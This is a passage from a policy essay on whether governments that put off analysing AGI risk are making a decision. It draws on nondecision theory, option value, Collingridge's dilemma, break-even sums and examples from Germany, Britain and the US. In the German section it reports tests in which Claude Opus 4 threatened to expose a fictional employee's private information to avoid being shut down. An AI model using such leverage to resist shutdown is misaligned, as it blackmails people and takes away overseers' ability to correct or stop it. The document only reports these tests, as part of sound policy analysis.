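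The US defence committees have more control over the Pentagon's work, because the law entitles them to its report and sets the date. They could use that report to check the Super Intelligence Force's findings, if the Force's report is also published. The Pentagon and the Force have to judge the risks of advanced AI at about the same time, and both can draw on secret intelligence. If they reached different conclusions about China's progress or the danger of losing control, legislators could ask each to explain the difference. Agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it looked, because Emil Michael's post gives him a part in both and they would probably rely on the same intelligence reports.

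## Is putting off the analysis itself a policy decision?

Parliaments can't question an assessment that nobody has written. A government with no assessment of AGI may say that it has not decided anything yet, but whether that is true depends on why it has none.

Imagine that in 2027 three governments have no backup network to protect their hospitals from AI-driven attacks. In the first, nobody senior has ever asked what advanced AI could do to a hospital, so officials would have to learn about the danger during an attack. In the second, the cabinet discussed the question and agreed to study it in 2029, so MPs at least have a date and can ask ministers why they chose it. In the third, officials studied the question for six months and advised ministers to build the network once AI could carry out a particular kind of attack. Patients are equally exposed in all three countries, but only the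 third government knows what it is waiting for. It has done the analysis first and will act later, as a flexible plan requires. The second government is a harder case because it put off the study itself.

### Nondecisions and other kinds of inaction

Bachrach and Baratz (1963) argued in *Decisions and Nondecisions* that political scientists who studied only decisions were missing an important kind of power. Sometimes a community's values, customs and power relations keep a grievance from becoming an issue that anyone has to decide. They called this nondecision-making, and took an example from a study of a small American town. Its school administrators had serious complaints but kept them to themselves, so nobody had to overrule them. They stayed quiet because they knew that the town's leaders held rural values, included few professionals and settled everything by unanimous vote.

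AGI could disappear from a government's agenda in the same way. An analyst in a health ministry might leave it out of a briefing because colleagues consider it science fiction, or because the risk-reporting form has no box for it. But Bachrach and Baratz distinguished nondecisions from "deciding not to act or deciding not to decide". In their terms, the cabinet that chose 2029 made an ordinary decision. The government that never asked may not have made a nondecision either, because a nondecision requires something to have suppressed the question, and its officials may simply not have thought of it.

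Debnam (1975) objected in *Nondecisions and Power* that the concept of a nondecision had not become a useful analytical tool, partly because it mixes covert control with general bias. The difference affects what a parliamentary committee can do. If a minister quietly removed AGI from an agenda to protect an investment deal, the committee could demand the papers. If nobody had thought to raise the subject, there would be no papers, and the committee would do better to ask for a study.

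Later scholars of public policy have sorted government inaction into five types by its cause.

| Type of inaction | How it might apply to AGI | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated | Ministers wait for better evidence | A date or an agreed trigger |
| Ideological | Ministers think the state should leave new technology to the market | A change of mind or of government |
| Imposed | A coalition partner or another ministry blocks the work | A deal, or the loss of the veto |
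| Reluctant | Ministers want the study but lack staff or money | A budget, or help from an ally |
| Inadvertent | Officials overlook the question because nothing like it has happened before | Somebody raising it |

Calculated and ideological inaction are clearly choices, while inadvertent inaction is not. Outsiders may struggle to tell them apart, because a minister who dislikes the subject can blame a lack of staff. The same scholars count something as inaction only if the government had a realistic alternative. They also see no general reason to prefer action, so calling a deferral a decision does not in itself criticise it.

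### The argument that deferral needs reasons

People who think that governments should justify a delay can argue as follows.

1. The state is already making long-lived choices whose value depends on how AI develops.
2. Without analysis, those choices rest on an assumption about AI that nobody has examined.
3. The capacity to do the analysis takes time to build, perhaps more time than any warning would give.
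4. Officials know all this.
5. Putting off the analysis is therefore a choice, and ministers owe reasons for it.

The first premise is true of only some choices. A finance ministry that borrows for thirty years is counting on income tax that might shrink if AI did much of the work. A government that pays to train 2,000 translators is assuming that they will find jobs. But a road bridge is worth about the same in most AI futures, short of a catastrophe. For the argument to work, only a few large choices have to depend on AI, although somebody has to work out which ones do.

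The second premise is weaker than it looks. Most plans assume that the next ten years will be much like the last ten, which is often a good forecast, and a department may also have borrowed someone else's analysis. The danger is greatest when a visible trend is about to make the next ten years different. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* gives the example of the electricity shortage for American data centres. It claims that a small office tracking the growth of computing power could have predicted the shortage years earlier, giving the government time to remove obstructive regulations. Former Trump officials founded the institute, which wants faster AI development, so support for early analysis isn't limited to people who fear AI. The claim about the shortage benefits from hindsight, because the same office might also have predicted shortages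 that never came. It is still plausible, since demand for power followed a measurable trend and power stations take years to build.

How long it takes to build capacity depends on what the state wants. Two officials can start reading published research next week. A testing laboratory takes much longer, partly because good staff are expensive. According to the America First Policy Institute, ordinary US federal salaries stop at $195,200, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earns over $500,000. Recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. Britain set up its institute quickly, but the staff who reported on Mythos within six days in April 2026 had more than two years of practice. In the earlier example of the power company, AI could go from a noticeable level of skill to a dangerous one in 10 to 23 months. A state that waited until AI reached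 the noticeable level could still commission a review of the research, but would probably be too late to build a laboratory.

In early 2026 some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues at RAND acknowledge that if these forecasters are right, AGI may arrive before much of the preparation is finished, even if governments begin at once. They call this an argument for urgency. It could also be a reason to spend the money on emergency measures that work within months instead of on institutions that need years.

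The fourth premise treats a government as if it had one mind. If a junior analyst understood the problem but the cabinet had never heard of it, it would be odd to accuse the cabinet of choosing to defer. Ministers who avoid asking so that they can later say they didn't know are still making a choice, however. Ignorance is also a much weaker excuse after a public warning, and British ministers can't use it at all, because the prime minister read his own advisers' warning aloud to MPs.

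A government's reasons for putting off a study can be as brief as the case allows. A sceptic could accept all four premises and still object that officials have also heard of supervolcanoes, solar storms and collapsing ocean currents, and would have time for nothing else if they had to justify every study they had not commissioned. But for a danger that affects few current decisions, one paragraph from a chief scientific adviser may be enough. AGI deserves more than a paragraph if the first premise holds for large parts of a state's spending.

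### What waiting is worth

The best reason for deferral is option value, which is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose the hospitals' backup network costs £1 billion and would save £3 billion if AI takes off, but nothing otherwise. Ministers think the chance of takeoff is 40 per cent, so building now gains £200 million on average (40 per cent of £3 billion, minus the £1 billion cost). If they wait a year, they will know whether AI has taken off, but the late start will reduce the saving to £2.8 billion. They would then build only if AI had taken off, for an average gain of £720 million (40 per cent of £1.8 billion), so the option to wait is worth £520 million.

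This is a strong argument for delaying the network, but not for delaying the study. The larger figure holds only if somebody in government can tell after a year which future has arrived, and that takes analysis. A study is also much easier to undo than a network. If ministers regret setting up a £20 million team, they can close it and lose only what they have spent. In practice, though, public bodies are harder to close than to open, so a cautious government would give the team a fixed term.

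Waiting may still improve the analysis, because better tests and longer records, many of them free, will exist next year. A long report written today could be out of date by the summer. These are stronger objections to a single large study than to a small team that revises its conclusions every few months.

The evidence may also not improve as ministers hope. Sarma and colleagues compare arguments about AGI to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic field, whose members do not yet agree on what counts as evidence or even on the right questions. If the comparison is fair, more data alone may not end the disputes. The RAND team concludes that waiting for experts to agree is unworkable, because they may keep disagreeing until events settle the matter.

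### Acting too early and too late

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to any new technology. While a technology is new, society can easily change it but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a hospital that tries AI diagnosis on one ward can drop it within a week. If the hospital has stopped training people to make diagnoses ten years later, it may need years to go back. Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct.

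The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" between acting on thin evidence and waiting without protection, which is closely related to Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge was mainly concerned with how a technology becomes entrenched, while the report focuses more on speed, because AI can acquire a new ability before anyone has gathered evidence about the last one.

Both dilemmas are about when to intervene. A government that cites them as a reason to postpone study has misread them, because study is one of the few ways to get knowledge earlier, while changes are still easy to make. But Collingridge's argument also implies that early study has limits. Some effects appear only when millions of people use a technology, and analysts working in 2026 will not foresee them all.

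### Scarce analysts and present harms

A small country may have only a dozen officials who can read AI test results critically. Suppose they work on AI-enabled fraud, and each prevents £5 million of losses a year. Moving four of them to AGI analysis would cost the public £20 million a year, many times their salaries, and the extra fraud would harm people now. Such a government could be right to put off the analysis.

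There are two partial replies. First, much of the work overlaps, because someone who knows how AI agents break into a bank also knows a good deal about how more capable agents might attack a power grid. Second, the supply of analysts can grow. In December 2025 the US government announced a Tech Force, which places groups of 1,000 technical staff in federal agencies for one or two years. The America First Policy Institute reports that the Tech Force received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Many of these people may be unqualified, and few other countries could attract as many. The institute also proposes a reserve of experts who would keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. This would suit a small country well, though some of the experts might work for the companies whose claims they were checking.

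The objection therefore supports a small team, shared staff and heavy use of other countries' research. It would justify doing nothing only if the government could not spare even one or two people.

### Giving speculation an official stamp

Early analysis could do harm by making weak claims look strong. If a cabinet paper called AGI likely by 2032, investors could quote it for years, whatever caveats it contained.

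Some of those who want governments to take AGI seriously also have a commercial interest. *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* (2026), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, calls AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, and asks the German state to make preparing for it a national priority. The dates may be reasonable, but Bitkom's members could profit from the public investment that might follow. Officials under pressure to produce something quickly could easily repeat such dates in a government document.

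A government that does no analysis is no better protected from these claims, because it cannot check them. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise wanted the ability to do so. A competent team could show that a claim is exaggerated, for example by finding that a system that does well in tests fails at ordinary office work.

People hired to study AGI have a reason to find it important. Officials can reduce this bias by including sceptics and by asking the team at the start what findings would justify shutting it down. They can also keep early drafts private, although the public then can't find mistakes in them.

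### Acts and omissions

Many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. If an AI company's system shuts down a hospital, the company caused the harm, and a government that never studied the danger seems at most negligent. On this view, calling the lack of study a "decision" misleadingly makes an omission sound like an act.

The American legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argue that the distinction between acting and failing to act makes little sense for governments. A private person can stay out of other people's affairs, but a state is always choosing between possible policies, and leaving something unregulated is one of them. A more ordinary reply is that some people have a duty to watch. For example, we blame a lifeguard who wasn't watching the pool when someone drowned, even if he did nothing to put the swimmer in danger.

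Critics can answer that a lifeguard is responsible for one pool, not for every stretch of water where someone might one day swim. This seems right, and it means the duty is stronger when the danger is more plausible and more serious. But the distinction between acts and omissions mainly affects how much blame ministers deserve afterwards. The argument above concludes only that they owe reasons for putting off the analysis, and people with a duty of care owe reasons for their omissions too.

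### Whether the costs are unequal

A common argument for early preparation is that preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues write that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and the state is unprepared, it may face chaotic regulation, the loss of its competitive position and dangerous systems without safeguards. If transformative AI arrives only in 2050, a state that prepared has merely invested early in expertise and testing, which would be useful anyway.

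However, money spent on speculative dangers cannot be spent on present ones. Premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups, obstruct defensive uses of AI and discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread out and arrive late, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. The RAND team adds that the argument for acting early can justify almost any spending if someone points to a large enough catastrophe. It recommends measures that are useful in many futures.

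This debate mixes the drawbacks of analysis with those of regulation. Nearly all the listed drawbacks of early preparation, from compliance costs to discouraged research, come from rules. A study causes none of them unless ministers act on it badly, so its main drawback is that it takes analysts away from other work. A study also has fewer of the listed benefits, because it does not itself put safeguards on dangerous systems or retrain workers, and it prevents losses only if it changes what somebody does. Both the drawbacks and the benefits of analysis alone are therefore smaller than the RAND argument suggests, and a government needs some idea of how large each is.

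### The break-even sum

Suppose a study costs £20 million and would prevent £10 billion of losses if a fast scenario arrived. The study pays for itself if the chance of that scenario is above 0.2 per cent (20 million divided by 10 billion). But ministers often ignore studies. If the findings change decisions only one time in ten, the expected saving in a fast scenario falls to £1 billion, and the chance has to be above 2 per cent.

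The sum still leaves out a good deal. In the table, each row adds something to the row above it.

| What the sum includes | Net cost | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| A study that always changes decisions | £20 million | 0.2% |
| It changes decisions one time in ten | £20 million | 2% |
| The analysts would otherwise have prevented £20 million of fraud | £40 million | 4% |
| A 1 in 20 chance that the study frightens ministers into wasting £500 million | £65 million | 6.5% |
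| A 1 in 20 chance that it stops a bad £200 million purchase, however AI develops | £55 million | 5.5% |

A few reasonable additions raise the threshold almost thirtyfold. The £10 billion also has to be what remains after paying for the measures the study recommends.

More important, the alternative to a study now is usually a study later. Suppose a team needs two years to become useful. If it starts at the end of 2026, it will be ready at the end of 2028, and if ministers wait five years, it will be ready at the end of 2033. An early start makes a difference only if the fast scenario arrives between those dates. On the straight-line assumption used earlier, the estimates of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply about an 8 per cent chance that AGI will arrive in that period. If half of such arrivals would cause the £10 billion loss, the chance of that loss is 4 per cent, which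 is below the last threshold in the table. Someone who gave AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving in the same period would put the chance of the loss at 20 per cent, well above the threshold. On these figures, a minister can defend putting off the £20 million study if they accept the panel's forecast, but not if they expect AGI sooner.

The two ministers could still agree on a smaller step, such as a £1 million review. If it changed decisions only one time in fifty, it would break even at 0.5 per cent. Both would approve it even if costs left out of the calculation tripled that figure. They could also learn from it whether their own country's loss would be closer to £1 billion or £100 billion, which affects the result as much as the forecast does.

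Governments should not use this calculation to justify unlimited spending on analysis. Raising the assumed loss from £10 billion to £10 trillion cuts the threshold from 5.5 per cent to 0.0055 per cent, which makes almost any study look worthwhile. Early spending is much easier to justify than later additions, so one safeguard is to ask what the next £20 million would add. If it raised the chance of changing decisions from 10 to 12 per cent, the original £10 billion loss would have to be at least 10 per cent likely for the extra money to break even, before counting any other costs.

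### Reasons that governments give

A government has little to gain by announcing that it will not study AGI, so its reasons for deferral are more likely to appear in its answers to other questions. Germany is a partial example. In July 2025, members of the AfD, a right-wing opposition party, asked the government about tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had threatened to expose a fictional employee's private information to avoid being shut down. The government replied, in Deutscher Bundestag's *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (2025), that it had no further information about the tests. It said its knowledge of general-purpose AI came from several sources, including the *International AI Safety Report*. It also said that EU law regulates AI models, that the European Commission's AI Office watches for unforeseen risks and reports to member states, and that Germany planned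 no national rules.

The Deutscher Bundestag document also reports about €7.9 million of federal spending in 2024 on interdisciplinary research into safe and ethical AI, down from €9.4 million the year before, and €50 million a year for five university AI centres that do some similar work. The exchange did not mention AGI by name, but Germany was not refusing to study it. The government was paying others to produce knowledge about AI, and somebody still had to work out what that knowledge meant for Germany.

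The German government's reasons for leaving this analysis to others vary in quality. Common European rules are a good reason not to write separate German ones, since developers would otherwise face up to 27 sets of requirements. But EU law does not stop Germany from studying its own weaknesses, which neither the AI Office nor the international report can do for it. The government's claim that it lacked information about Claude is the least convincing, because Anthropic had published its own account of the tests two months earlier. The government may have wanted to tell an opposition party as little as possible. A year later, Bitkom still considered Germany insufficiently prepared for an AGI scenario.

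Governments might also put off analysis because the risks are uncertain. In December 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked what assessment the British government had made of the risks of superintelligent AI. The minister began by noting "considerable debate and uncertainty" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Britain had not put off all analysis, since it already had a testing institute and a set of official scenarios. Other governments could cite the same uncertainty to explain why they have done no analysis.

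By contrast, participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting in the Capitol broadly agreed that uncertainty strengthens the case for early planning. The Federation held the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI and paid for the work, so the agreement may partly reflect who attended. The Federation also reported in January 2026 that the US government had not developed robust contingency plans for the risks of future systems. This was before the Pentagon committee's deadline and the creation of the Super Intelligence Force.

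A study of AI risk is most valuable to a government that is undecided about what to do and could learn something that would change its decision. A government that is certain AI will be harmless, or that has already decided to prepare for the worst, learns nothing useful from one. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason either to commission a study or to put it off. Ministers who cite uncertainty as a reason to wait should be able to say why they think a study would not reduce it, or why no decision would change if it did.

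### What a reasoned deferral would contain

A government can defer the analysis responsibly at very little cost. The cabinet that chose 2029 could publish a page listing the large AI-dependent decisions it expects to take before then, whose research it will rely on in the meantime, and which official will read it. The page would also explain why 2029 is soon enough and what event would bring the study forward, such as a successful AI attack on a hospital in a similar country. MPs could check each year whether the reasons still held. If officials could not name the decisions that depend on AI, ministers would have a good reason to pay for the £1 million review first.
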